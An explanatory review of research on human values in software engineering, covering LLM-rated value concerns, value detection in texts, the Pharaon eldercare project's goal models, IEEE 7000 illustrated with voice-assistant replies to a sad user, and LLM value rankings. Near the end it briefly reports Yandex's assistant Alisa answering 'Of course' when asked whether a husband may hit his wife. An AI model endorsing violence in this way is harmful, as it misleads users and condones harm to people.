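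The 82 concerns about personal data are spread across self-direction, security, power, conformity and stimulation. The themes are therefore more useful to developers than the value categories, because a single change may address concerns from all five.

### Six newer models rate the list

Mougouei and colleagues also had six other models, including GPT-5 and o3, act as experienced app developers and rate the 229 concerns on five-point scales for evidence, likelihood and detail. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the models agreed with one another. On average, two models' ratings differed by 0.87 points, which the researchers describe as moderate agreement.

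Even that may overstate the agreement, because this measure doesn't correct for chance. Two raters who chose at random among the middle three points would differ by 0.89 on average. On the evidence scale, one pair of models differed by 1.60, the same as the average for random choices among all five points. This should have been the easiest scale, since the models only had to compare each concern with the documentation.

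GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and gpt-oss gave average scores between 3.0 and 3.1 to concerns that had already passed every human check, while the two smallest models gave about 3.8. A 3 means that the evidence needs some interpretation, that the harm is plausible with some doubt, and that a developer could only partly act on the description. The researchers included no rejected concerns, so we don't know whether the newer models would have given those lower scores.

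### Recognising values in other texts

To report a value concern, a model has to judge whether something could go wrong and which value it would affect. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test the second judgment on posts, arguments and news articles, whose writers often express values.

People agree little with each other about which values such texts express. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans and had them rate posts from X for the 19 values in Schwartz's newer list. When two people's ratings of the same post were used to rank the values, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between people and GPT-4o, the average was 0.17. Most posts express few values, so a small difference in ratings can change a ranking a lot, and the researchers regard these figures as a lower bound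 on agreement.

Further training GPT-4o on 600 posts about which people had largely agreed raised its correlation with individual raters to 0.29. It then agreed with people better than they agreed with one another. Adding each person's answers to 25 extra questions raised the correlation to 0.33. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. An engineer who cares strongly about independence may likewise find more threats to it in a manual.

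*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used 4,503 of the same posts. Measured against the raters' consensus, its language model had a typical error of 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for an individual rater. This is a good result for estimating average opinion, although a model can come close to an average simply by avoiding extreme ratings. The average also may not reflect what a particular user minds.

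*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models could choose the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten categories. The models' first choice was right 68% of the time, and the right category was among their first three 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 86% right. Two other language models had supplied the reference labels, and the researchers used only texts on which those two agreed, so ordinary texts are probably harder. Two human annotators then labelled every text and agreed on the category for 62%.

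Some of the models' mistakes went mainly in one direction. They labelled 30% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 3% of the benevolence texts as universalism. For example, they can classify a demand for equal access as a story about kindness. They also tended to mistake tradition for conformity, conformity for security, and security for power. They confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions. About half of all mistakes confused neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as the models' general bias towards certain labels would produce.

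### Context, size and definitions

More text and bigger models don't reliably improve value detection. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested it on single sentences from news articles and political manifestos. They compared three general language models (12, 72 and 123 billion parameters) with two much smaller models trained for the task. They scored each model by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all 19 values so that rare values count as much as common ones.

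The small trained models scored 0.025 and 0.038 higher when they could read the whole document instead of the sentence alone, while the general models did slightly or clearly worse. On single sentences, the 123-billion-parameter model scored 0.208, just below the 72-billion one at 0.215. The best small model reached 0.314 and the best general model 0.241, both with extra definitions and guidance. The general models had no training examples, so the comparison doesn't show that small models are better in principle. A score of 0.314 is also too low to rely on such a detector for an individual sentence.

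Definitions helped every model a little, by 0.013 to 0.030. The researchers also gave the 12-billion-parameter model random passages from their collection of definitions and guidance. The random passages made almost no difference, so it mattered that the passages suited the sentence.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *EAVIT*, using a test set of arguments. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.58 when prompts covered all 20 values in their scheme. The score rose to 0.69 when a smaller trained model first narrowed these to about three uncertain candidates and the prompts defined only those. These prompts also used less than a fifth as much text.

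Yeste and Rosso (2026) found in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* that compact language models on their own do worse than trained detectors, but adding them to a group of detectors that vote sometimes improves the results. Sorting sentences first into Schwartz's broad groups of values and then into individual values did not reliably improve the results.

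### What may apply to software texts

The scores themselves won't transfer from political texts to API manuals. A politician who argues for border controls may be expressing a concern for security, but a manual for a camera API expresses no values, so the model has to infer what an app could do with the camera and how its users would feel about it. A model that identifies values perfectly in political texts could still invent a feature as vague as "manage user data".

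The confusions between neighbouring values are more likely to carry over, because they concern what the categories mean. For example, if an API locks an account after five wrong passwords, a model that mistakes security for power might report that the API dominates its users, and a developer who trusted the label might remove a useful protection. A developer who asked for the model's second and third choices would often find the right value among them, and the explanation would show why the lock exists.

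The advice about definitions also seems safe to follow, because the small test on 33 APIs agrees with the two studies of other texts, and giving a model the definitions of a few likely values takes little effort. The results on context are harder to apply. GPT-4 received nearly all of each API's documentation, but the information it lacked was often elsewhere, such as in the phone's rules about asking permission or in the app's code.

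Training a model on software texts would be the natural next step, since training helped with posts and political articles. That would require many more examples than the 21 concerns people found in the 42 APIs. Every concern on the final list of 229 began as a suggestion from GPT-4, so a model trained on that list would learn to find the kinds of concerns GPT-4 finds, without any examples of those it misses. Researchers would do better to have several engineers read the same documentation without any suggestions and record where they disagree.

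## The Pharaon project: reading values out of existing requirements

Teams write requirements before any code exists, so values found at that stage could still shape the product. Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia, with two colleagues in Australia, looked for values in the requirements of Pharaon, a European Union project that ran from December 2019 to 2024. About 40 partners from 12 countries wanted to help older people stay healthy and independent, and to support the relatives and professionals who look after them. They tested their technology in six large pilots, two in Spain and one each in Italy, Portugal, the Netherlands and Slovenia.

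In *Identifying human values from goal models*, Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues (2023) picked three of the pilots at random: the Italian, the Dutch and the Slovenian. Pharaon's pilot results (2024) describe all three. The Italian pilot gave older adults a social network on a tablet or television, and gave caregivers a dashboard for monitoring the older adults' health. The Dutch pilot offered an activity tracker and a virtual cooking coach. In the Slovenian pilot, retirement homes used smart bracelets, air quality sensors and video calls.

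The project had planned to collect requirements in face-to-face workshops, but the pandemic prevented most of them. *Involving Older Adults During COVID-19 Restrictions in Developing an Ecosystem* (Mooses, Camacho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the six pilots consulted 473 people, only 95 of them older adults. The others included caregivers, health professionals, technology companies and officials, and 250 of them only filled in an online questionnaire. In Slovenia, care staff followed a script to run a seminar for the residents while the project team watched by video. Knowing the staff made it easier for the residents to share their experiences, but perhaps not to complain about their care.

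### What a system should do, be and make people feel

In some of the online workshops, moderators asked what a future system should do, how it should be, how it should make people feel and who should be involved. The project turned such answers into motivational goal models, which are tree diagrams with the system's purpose at the top and more specific goals below it. Functional goals describe what the system does, quality goals describe how well it does it, and emotional goals describe how a person in a particular role should feel when using it.

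In *Pharaon posts!*, Taveter gives the example of cognitive stimulation, such as memory exercises. The functional goal is to provide cognitive stimulation. The quality goals are that the exercises should be personalised and not treat older people like children. The emotional goals are that older people should feel amused, empowered and cared for. Before "personalised" can become a requirement, somebody has to decide what should change from person to person.

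One of the Italian models has "manage health" at the top, with the quality goal "easy to use". The table's first three columns show some of the emotional goals in the Italian models, and the last column shows the values that Iqbal and colleagues linked to them.

| Functional goal | Role | Should feel | Value categories (and items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage health | Older adult | Informed | Self-direction (independence, self-respect), security (healthy, sense of belonging) |
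| Manage health | Relative or friend who gives care | Informed | Power (social power), benevolence (helpful, responsible) |
| Manage health | Professional caregiver | Aware | Achievement (influential, capable), conformity (honouring parents and elders), power (authority) |
| Manage health | Older adult | Stress-free | Hedonism (pleasure, enjoying life), self-direction (independence, privacy) |
| Make behaviour suggestions | Older adult | Safe | Security (healthy) |

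### From "informed" to power

An analyst links an emotional goal to a value by looking at who should have the feeling and what the system is doing at the time, then choosing the value items that seem to explain it. The first two rows of the table show why the role matters. An older man wants to feel informed about his own health, which the analysts took to indicate self-direction and security. His daughter wants to feel informed about her father's health. The analysts reasoned that this lets her be helpful and responsible, which are items of benevolence, but that good care also requires power over people and resources.

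The benevolence label is convincing. The power label reflects what a role requires rather than what a person values. A daughter may need some control over her father's medicines without caring about status or dominance, which is what Schwartz means by power. Some other labels look even weaker. It isn't obvious why information about one's health should bring a sense of belonging, and the professional caregiver seems to have received "honouring parents and elders" because her patients are old. That label is the only instance of conformity in the Italian results.

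Five of the paper's authors did the linking. Two of them first tried it on a model from Andalusia, which they left out of the results, and discussed the outcome with a social scientist who knew Schwartz's theory well. After a training workshop, two pairs of analysts practised on one model while the social scientist, the fifth analyst, moderated and made the final choice of labels. All five then separately labelled all six models from the three pilots. In one workshop per pilot, again moderated by the social scientist, they discussed each label they disagreed on until everyone accepted it.

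The procedure was careful, and it involved a social scientist, which is an advantage over studies in which software engineers applied the theory alone. But the paper doesn't report how often the five agreed before the workshops. Cohen's kappa works with any number of categories, although the paper suggests that it suits codes with two and that negotiation is better for codes with more. Kappa is awkward here because one goal can have several labels, but the researchers could have used a related measure or calculated kappa for each category separately. This would have taken little work, because the five separate sets of labels already existed. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, whom the researchers cite for the negotiation method, recommend improving a coding scheme until measured reliability or agreement is acceptable.

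Without this figure, there is little support for the paper's claim that any requirements engineer on the project who has studied Schwartz's theory could do the same. The researchers have published the goal models, so a second team could test the claim by labelling them without seeing the first team's results.

### Nine categories out of ten

The six models contained 46 emotional goals, to which the analysts attached 79 value categories. Security was the most common with 20, followed by self-direction with 15, while conformity had four and universalism two. The analysts used 28 value items, but the paper gives the total as 52 in one place and 58 in another.

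Nine of the ten categories therefore appeared, all except tradition. In the discussion, the authors instead name universalism as the missing category, and their only explanation is that this "can be due to the nature of the project". They count universalism twice in the results, so this is probably a slip, and they may have meant tradition.

They may be right that a health project gives people little reason to mention tradition. The choice of pilots also affects the counts. The Portuguese pilot, which was not among the three, had goals such as raising awareness of green areas, so including it would probably have added to the count for universalism. A missing label doesn't show that the older adults cared little about tradition, because nobody gave them a values questionnaire such as the PVQ.

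The nine categories that did appear are weak evidence too. In the Italian results, 15 emotional goals received 30 category labels, and the single word "informed" received four different ones. When analysts can attach two or three categories to each goal, they will find most of the ten categories in almost any project. If they had picked all 79 labels at random, all ten categories would have appeared more than 99% of the time. The analysts didn't choose at random, but a count that random choices would almost always exceed can't show that they chose well. Applying the same procedure to a parking app would be a useful comparison, because finding nine categories there as well would suggest that the number depends more on the procedure than on Pharaon.

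The ranking of the categories might be more informative, but it depends on a few items. "Healthy" and "sense of belonging" were the two most frequent, and they account for every security label in the Italian results. "Healthy" is a poor basis for calling security the users' main value because it often lies far from security on Schwartz's map. Iqbal and colleagues name self-direction and stimulation as the top categories in the Italian pilot, but security and benevolence occur just as often in their table of Italian results, five times each.

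The researchers think the two most frequent items indirectly validate their results, because health and belonging are among Pharaon's main objectives. But the analysts had read the project's requirements report and were labelling models with goals such as "manage health" and "maintain relationships", so the match shows that they understood the project, not that its users hold these values as guiding principles in life. Iqbal and colleagues say they had not yet been able to check the values with end users.

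### Did the values reach the users?

Finding a value in a goal model doesn't show that the finished system serves it, since the model only records what people hoped for. Iqbal and colleagues answer that eliciting values early increases the chance that developers will build them in. This is plausible, because changing a plan takes less work than changing a product. As evidence that values matter, they cite studies in which values influenced whether people intended to install an app, and a 66% drop in trust in Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook users' data was used for political purposes without their consent. These examples suggest that ignoring values harms a product, but they don't compare projects that elicited values early with projects that did not.

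They argue more specifically that developers can easily turn motivational goal models into user stories, which are short descriptions of what a person in a given role wants from the system and why. Pharaon did this with its goals, but the values came later. The project collected its requirements in 2020 and used them to define the first architecture, whereas the study with the value labels dates from 2023, when Italian households were already using the technology. The researchers leave it to future work to show that values carry over from goals to detailed requirements.

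The labels can predict little about the results of the pilots. Security was the most frequent category in both the Dutch and the Slovenian models, but the pilots had different results. In Slovenia, according to Pharaon, video calls and a simplified phone app reduced loneliness by 17% in the group that used them. In the Netherlands, the technologies don't seem to have affected health, quality of life or social cohesion, all of which were good from the start. Pharaon's summary of the whole project nevertheless describes the overall impact on well-being as "consistently positive".

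The Italian pilot did return to its emotional goals. *Promoting Older Adults' Independent Living with Assistive Technology* (Fiorini, Pani and colleagues, 2024) reports that 62 older adults answered questions about five of these goals after six months. Thirty had used the monitoring service (a smartwatch and home sensors) and 32 the social network. A comparison with the Italian goal models shows that most of the questions had lost their connection to the original function.

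| Emotional goal | What it belonged to in the models | What the questionnaire asked |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Managing one's health | Whether people had more information about their health |
| Involved | Managing one's health, maintaining relationships | Whether they felt more involved in interacting with technology |
| Empowered | Managing one's health, socialising | Whether they felt more conscious in using technology |
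| Safe | Receiving suggestions about behaviour | Whether they felt safer in using the technology |
| Stress-free | Managing one's health | Whether technology use made them feel less stressed |

Only the first question is still about health, and it is the only one on which the two services clearly differed. Users of the monitoring service gave higher ratings (p = 0.005), as one would expect, since they could see their step count on their wrist. Even with five comparisons, a result this strong is unlikely to be chance. On the other four questions, Fiorini and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that both services had met the needs. But two services can score alike because neither has much effect, or because participants are polite to the people who installed the equipment. This part of the study had no control group to rule that out.

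The questionnaire measured feelings rather than Schwartz's values, but the result for "informed" is useful even without a link to those values. A team can ask people whether they feel informed about their health, compare the answers for two versions of a service, and keep the version that leaves people feeling better informed.

### A value with a function attached

For a developer, the main advantage of goal models over app reviews is that they link each emotional goal to a function and a role. A review such as "Alexa doesn't listen to me" doesn't show what the user was trying to do. The Italian models link feeling safe to the suggestions the system makes about an older person's behaviour, so a developer can see where to start. The models also include people who would never write a review, such as a retirement-home resident without a smartphone, though often only through what others said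 on their behalf.

A goal model can also reveal conflicts between roles that share a function. The older adult should feel stress-free while managing his health, and the analysts linked this partly to privacy. For the same function, his daughter should feel informed. Showing her every night of bad sleep may serve her goal at the expense of his. The team could require that the older adult choose which readings each relative can see, and test this by hiding the sleep data and logging in as the daughter.

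The value label is useful here, because few developers would think of privacy on reading "stress-free". But the analysts made that connection, and the older adults may have meant something else, such as a device that doesn't beep. It is best to check the label with them before anyone builds the feature.

Iqbal and colleagues list the values for each role without examining such conflicts. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a newer method that links each system goal to the values behind it so engineers can look for trade-offs.

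Turning emotional requirements into software features remains the hard part. *Two Integration Pathways in Human-Centered Requirements Engineering* (2026), a research review, discusses five studies that add emotional requirements to goal models. Only one proposes a systematic way to turn these into functional and quality goals, by breaking each emotional goal into smaller ones and matching those to characteristics of the system. Pharaon's analysts worked in the other direction, from emotional goals up to broad values, which takes them further from anything a developer can build. Other methods, including the engineering standard IEEE 7000, start with values and derive requirements from them.

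## From values to requirements: the IEEE 7000 standard and a voice assistant

In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", an American voice assistant replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle them, and a Russian one replied that nobody had ever said life was fun. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, use these replies to introduce a standard for turning values into requirements. In their view, the first reply conveys closeness and compassion, while the second promotes mental toughness, personal robustness and discipline. Because children may grow up hearing one or the other, they want developers to choose deliberately.

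The team at the Russian company Yandex apparently did. The example comes from *The Quantified Heart*, an essay by Aronson and Duportail (2018). In the essay, the American assistant is Google's, but Spiekermann and Winkler attribute its reply to Amazon's Alexa. Aronson and Duportail interviewed the product manager of Yandex's assistant, Alisa, who confirmed that his team had written the reply in advance. He said Russians would appreciate some irony and dark humour more than sweetness. Following the standard gives a team a record of which value a reply serves, who agreed to it and how to tell whether it works, which even a team that knows its audience well may lack.

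### How IEEE 7000 works

IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 7000 in September 2021, after five years of work. Two other standards bodies, ISO and IEC, adopted it a year later. Organisations of any size can use it, but its use is "wholly voluntary", according to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and Winkler was a member, so they know the standard well but also have an interest in its success.

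The standard describes a process but doesn't specify the results. For example, it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, according to a summary by ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022). Two teams could follow every step and still design assistants that give the sad user opposite replies.

Spiekermann also uses "value" differently from Schwartz. Her approach builds on the philosopher Max Scheler, and *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) compares values to geometric principles, which hold regardless of what people prefer. On this view, the tough reply would not be right just because most Russians in a survey preferred it.

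Spiekermann and Winkler define a "core value" as something that people want for its own sake and that is central to the system, such as helpfulness. A "value quality" is a way users experience that value, such as quick access to staff in a shop. A "value disposition" is the product feature that makes this experience possible, such as a green help button in the shop's app. These separate terms improve on studies of app reviews, which often used one word for both what people care about and what a product does.

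A team starts with the context, meaning what the system will do and where people will use it. An adult alone at night or a child in a full kitchen may tell a smart speaker "I am so sad", and the same reply may not suit both. The team then brings in stakeholders, the people the system affects, including some who never use it. For the sad user, stakeholders could include parents, helpline staff and the friends the user might otherwise have called. A "Value Lead", who should know both ethics and engineering, guides the discussions, and management has to commit enough time and money.

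The group then looks for values by asking three questions, each from a different ethical theory. The last column of the table shows what stakeholders might say about the two replies.

| Ethical theory | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences | Which values would the system help or harm if people used it on a large scale? | It comforts people who have nobody to talk to at night, but friends may get fewer calls |
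| Virtue ethics, which is about good character | How would the system affect people's character in the long run? | Children may learn to cope by themselves, or learn that nobody cares |
| Duty ethics, which is about principles | Which principles that the system affects do team members want to preserve in society? | A machine should not pretend to have feelings |

A fourth question can come from a culture's own philosophical or spiritual tradition. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) reports that different theories lead people to different views of a technology, which is a good reason to use more than one.

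The questions produce many answers. In three case studies, participants found 16 to 19 values each on average. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up in Vienna found 54 ways it could harm a value and 63 ways it could promote one. The team sorts the answers into groups, each made up of a core value and its qualities. *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) reports 13 such groups for the start-up. The team then uses law and philosophy to add what the participants missed. For example, people who worry about a voice assistant's privacy may mention secret recordings and the sale of their data, but European data protection law contains many more principles.

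Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values by seven criteria. One is that the organisation must not use people merely as a means to an end, and another is that its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking by their own principles. Laws and human rights agreements can raise a value's rank. If a system's likely harm outweighs its good, Spiekermann advises against building it.

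For each pair of a core value and a quality, the team writes an "ethical value requirement". This is more concrete than the quality but may concern the organisation rather than the software. For example, the shop with the help button must employ enough staff to answer the calls. For the technical part, the team asks what could stop it from meeting each requirement (a threat) and designs a feature to prevent this (a control). If something critical like health is at stake, the team also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is. A numbered register links every control to its core value, so people can look up years later why a feature exists.

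### Closeness or robustness

For the sad user, this process could lead to either of two hypothetical sets of requirements.

| Step | Core value: closeness | Core value: personal robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Value quality | Users feel that someone has listened | Users feel able to get through a bad evening by themselves |
| Ethical value requirement | Users who mention sadness can talk about it for as long as they like | Users who mention sadness get help to act and do not come to depend on the assistant |
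| System requirement | The assistant acknowledges the feeling, asks what happened and lets the user end the conversation | The assistant suggests one thing the user can do within ten minutes, then ends the conversation |
| Test | Play 100 recorded sentences about sadness. At least 95 replies acknowledge the feeling and ask a question, and the assistant never ends the conversation first | Play the same 100 sentences. At least 95 replies contain one such suggestion and no question, and the assistant then stops |

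No assistant can pass both tests, because the first requires it to keep the conversation open and the second requires it to stop.

Each version also needs controls. People may get used to confiding in the first assistant and stop calling their friends, so it could offer to ring someone the user has chosen. A grieving user may hear the second assistant's brisk suggestion as contempt, so it could leave out the suggestion after any mention of a death. A more serious threat in both versions is that the user may be thinking of suicide. Whichever value the team prefers, it should require the assistant to offer to connect the user to a crisis line if there are signs of this.

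Schwartz's categories would not have settled whether the voice assistant should offer a cuddle or a hard truth. A team whose users valued benevolence most could defend the cuddle because it comforts people, or the hard truth because a good friend sometimes tells one.

### Values, norms and requirements

Van de Poel's *Design for values* (2024) describes a hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm expresses what it means to respect a value in a particular setting, and a design requirement makes the norm specific enough to implement. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* retells his example of battery cages, in which the value is animal welfare. Chickens in their natural habitat like to walk around, which suggests the norm that caged hens should have room to do so. The requirement could be a minimum floor area per hen.

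*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) points out that the lower levels cannot be deduced from the higher ones. Someone has to judge whether room to walk is an important part of a hen's welfare and how many square centimetres are enough.

For the sad user, the value could be closeness, and the norm could be that nobody should feel alone with their sadness. A team could meet this norm with a warm reply or with a call to the user's sister. It can't decide from the value alone which to choose, or whether 95 good replies out of 100 are enough, just as an app's developer couldn't decide from the value of honesty whether to refund a charge within five days or ten.

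A team can also work upwards from a design feature by asking what it is for, much as the analysts of Pharaon's goal models looked for the values behind feelings. This also takes judgement. Spiekermann and Winkler interpret Alisa's reply as promoting toughness, but the product manager spoke of irony and dark humour, so his team may mainly have wanted to amuse people.

### Difficulties on the way down

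A single value can lead to different designs. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and shows that they would lead to different health apps. The same is true of voice assistants. If privacy means secrecy, the assistant should delete the recording of "I am so sad" at once. If it means control, the assistant should ask the user whether to keep the recording. If it means "contextual integrity", information should flow only where people find it appropriate, so the assistant might pass the recording to the user's doctor but never to an employer.

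A single feature can affect many values. *Investigating the potential impact of values on requirements and software engineering* (Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues, 2021) shows this with British apps for tracing Covid-19 infections. In May 2020, the National Health Service (NHS) adopted a design that sent users' details and recent contacts to a central database. In September, it switched to one that only sent warnings to the contacts' phones. The central database was worse for privacy and freedom, but it allowed a more targeted analysis of risks and provided better data for research, which appeals to altruism.

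Sutcliffe and colleagues also drew up a table of what 16 values imply for software, largely by discussing them until they agreed. For honesty, they suggest features that explain what the system is doing, and for broad-mindedness, letting users configure it. The table could help a team that has never thought about values, but most entries are far from requirements. For five of the values, including responsibility and self-respect, it lists "functional allocation" (dividing the work between people and machines). For helpfulness, it lists user support and the behaviour of software agents. From this, the voice assistant's developers can tell which part of the product to look at, but not what the assistant should say to a sad user.

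The second NHS app did better in the value analysis, and more people downloaded it, about 35% compared with 20% for the first. But both apps missed the 60% target, which values alone could not explain. Sutcliffe and colleagues suspect that people also consider the effort, so they added up costs and benefits for both apps and for a third, in which people report their symptoms daily. The totals don't explain much either, because the second NHS app and the symptom app both scored −1, although only 10% to 15% of potential users downloaded the symptom app, which had no advertising.

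Values can also conflict in a design. In van de Poel's example, a lighter car uses less energy but is harder to equip with airbags and other safety features. Designers can put both values on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each, interpret one of them differently, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. For the sad user, setting a minimum for each value could mean that the assistant asks one question and then makes one suggestion.

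Under IEEE 7000, people rank the core values instead of trading them off. But a ranking doesn't show how much of the second value a team may sacrifice for a little more of the first. The ranking can also change when the team checks it against the law. Spiekermann describes a fashion shop whose elderly customers cared more about getting help than about keeping their location private. In 2021, she wrote that the legal check ensures that privacy ends up ahead of help. A year later, she and Winkler wrote only that privacy might come first, or at least rank high enough for the system to comply with the law.

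In a June 2026 workshop paper, *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues argued for making trade-offs explicit. They want stakeholders to compare alternative designs together, and the team to record which values it put first and what it gave up. The assistant's team might record that it chose one question and one suggestion over longer conversations because parents feared their children would confide in a speaker instead of in them. Making trade-offs explicit is one of the paper's five "design requirements" for systems in which values are central. The others are to capture the diversity of people's values, make values traceable, evaluate how the system's behaviour realises them, and adapt the system as those values change. These aims are sensible, but developers couldn't test for them as they stand, and Herrmann and colleagues leave trying them on real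 systems to future work.

Stakeholders may agree on a value and still disagree about what it means or requires. A teenager and her father might both want the family's assistant to promote closeness. She wants to be able to confide in it, while he wants it to encourage her to talk to him instead. Van de Poel describes a technique in which the team includes features that most people want and avoids those that some strongly oppose. Herrmann and colleagues object that this ignores differences in power. In this family, the father, who paid for the speaker, may well get his way. Van de Poel also points out that people can agree on a requirement for different reasons. Father and daughter could both accept an assistant that offers to ring someone she has chosen.

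Even when everyone agrees, it is hard to test whether a product serves a value, and Van de Poel writes that there are currently no good methods for doing so. The tests for the two replies only check what the assistant does, so the assistant could pass them while users feel no closer to anyone. Measuring conversation length wouldn't help, because long conversations could mean that people feel heard or that they have stopped talking to their friends. It would be better to give several hundred volunteers one of the two versions at random and ask them after a month how lonely they feel and how well they cope with bad days.

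### For and against lists

Spiekermann argues for starting with the context mainly because ready-made lists of values mislead teams. She cites a review of 84 lists of principles, which found that the most common values are transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. None of these would lead the assistant's developers to think about closeness or toughness.

She also argues that lists prime people to find what they have just read about. For example, students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking elderly customers in the fashion shop. One group had received a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, and found that the most important value was help. Spiekermann gives no figures, and the two groups differed in more than the list. Talking to customers may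 explain the different results better than the list does.

Researchers who use Schwartz's theory can reply that his list is much longer than the ones she criticises. It includes "helpful" and self-discipline, as well as values with no moral content, such as pleasure. Hussain, Shahin and colleagues (2021), in *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?*, call his theory the most comprehensive and empirically validated to date, and add that its circular arrangement of values shows which ones conflict. Like any fixed list, his also makes studies comparable.

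If different ethical theories lead people to different views of a technology, then the three ethical questions also prime people, though probably less narrowly than a list of five principles does.

The two sides differ less than they seem to, because a team that follows IEEE 7000 also consults lists, but later. It uses law and philosophy to complete the core values, and considers existing ethical guidelines when ranking them. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023), a method for designing chatbots and voice assistants, follows a similar order. Participants first extract values from scenarios and then sort them into categories, which helps to rank the values and reduce bias. For the assistant, stakeholders could start by talking about sad evenings. The team could then go through Schwartz's categories and ask about any that nobody had raised. If it asked about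 tradition, for example, it might learn that a religious user would like the assistant to suggest a prayer.

### Values in a company's daily work

Hussain and colleagues wanted to add values to a process that companies already use. Agile teams build software in short cycles, and the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe) coordinates many such teams. For a year, the researchers worked with the IT unit of a large public organisation, which has about 500 staff. They interviewed 16 practitioners and watched four two-day planning meetings. The discussions were mostly about features, deadlines and dependencies between teams. Values hardly came up, though related subjects such as accessibility did. One interviewee said that SAFe's focus on business made it "a little soulless".

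The simplest proposal is to name the value in the "so that" part of a user story, which gives the reason for the feature. For example, a story could read, "As someone who lives alone, I want the assistant to ask what happened when I say I'm sad, so that I feel less alone." This takes almost no effort and keeps the reason attached to the feature. Other proposals include meetings about possible violations of values, and five new roles called values champions, mentors, translators, promoters and officers.

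Like the 14 strategies for farming apps in Bangladesh, these are suggestions from practitioners rather than results of a trial. The researchers had sent the interviewees material on Schwartz's theory before asking them where values could enter SAFe, so the interviewees were likely to find many places. Only one of the 16 interviewees was a developer, and developers may be less keen on five new roles.

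### Leaving the ranking to a language model

A team without time for workshops might ask a language model which requirements matter most. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, tested how models rank the values of responsible AI, such as fairness and safety. They screened 23 models for consistency, gave 15 of them three tasks about values, and had the eight most consistent also rank requirements. They compared the models' answers with those that 607 people representative of the US population and 140 AI practitioners gave in a 2022 study.

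In the first task, the models picked the five most important of 12 values. The top five for the eight most consistent models were fairness, safety, transparency, accountability and privacy, the same as for the practitioners. The general public's top five included performance instead of fairness. When the models had to choose between two values, they also tended to put fairness and privacy ahead of performance.

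The eight models then ranked user stories for four systems, including a glucose monitor for people with diabetes and a program that predicts whether a music playlist will succeed. In three of the four, performance now came first or second. Yamani and colleagues conclude that models' stated values don't reliably carry over to requirements.

Their figures support this more strongly than they suggest. For each model, setting and value, they compared the value's rank by the model's importance ratings with its rank among the requirements. In 151 of 192 cases (79%), the two ranks were at most two places apart, which they count as aligned or almost aligned. But with only six requirements to rank, two random rankings without ties would put a value within two places 67% of the time and in the same place 17% of the time. The models put it in the same place in 18% of cases.

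However, the difference between the tasks is not necessarily a fault. A glucose monitor that gives wrong readings is dangerous, so someone who cares most about safety has good reason to put performance first. The study also doesn't show whether people would have been more consistent, because only the models ranked the requirements. One of them, o1-mini, had written the first draft of the requirements, which the researchers then edited. All the models date from about 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A team can still use a model's ranking as a draft, but shouldn't assume that a model will prioritize a requirement about fairness just because it rates fairness as important.

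### Does any method change a product?

There is little evidence that any of these methods does. For IEEE 7000, Spiekermann and Winkler cite Yoma, a UNICEF platform. Its chief technology officer told Spiekermann in an interview that the approach would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", and that he would definitely use it again. But the figure is his own estimate, and it concerns the design process rather than the finished platform.

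The telemedicine case was less encouraging because the company had already settled on its business purpose and its management was reluctant to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that their approach uncovered ten times as many potential harms to values as ordinary development does. Some increase is to be expected when people look for harms. The company still has to act on what they find, and Spiekermann and Winkler warn that this may mean giving up preferred suppliers and finding investors who will pay for it.

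Van de Poel sees few good examples in which designers addressed several values from start to finish and someone then systematically evaluated the result. Sutcliffe and colleagues know of only two value-based methods with industrial validation, one of which Sutcliffe helped to develop. The NHS changed the design of its Covid app, but Sutcliffe and colleagues did their value analysis afterwards, so it can't have caused the change.

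Alisa also changed, because of a public complaint. In October 2017, an artist asked the assistant whether it was OK for a husband to hit his wife, and it replied, "Of course." Her post about this spread widely, and Yandex promised to keep filtering what Alisa said. Six months later, Aronson and Duportail asked the same question and got the answer "He can, although he shouldn't." A team could have tested this question before release without any theory of values, but somebody would have had to think of it. Talking with a wide range of stakeholders makes that more likely.
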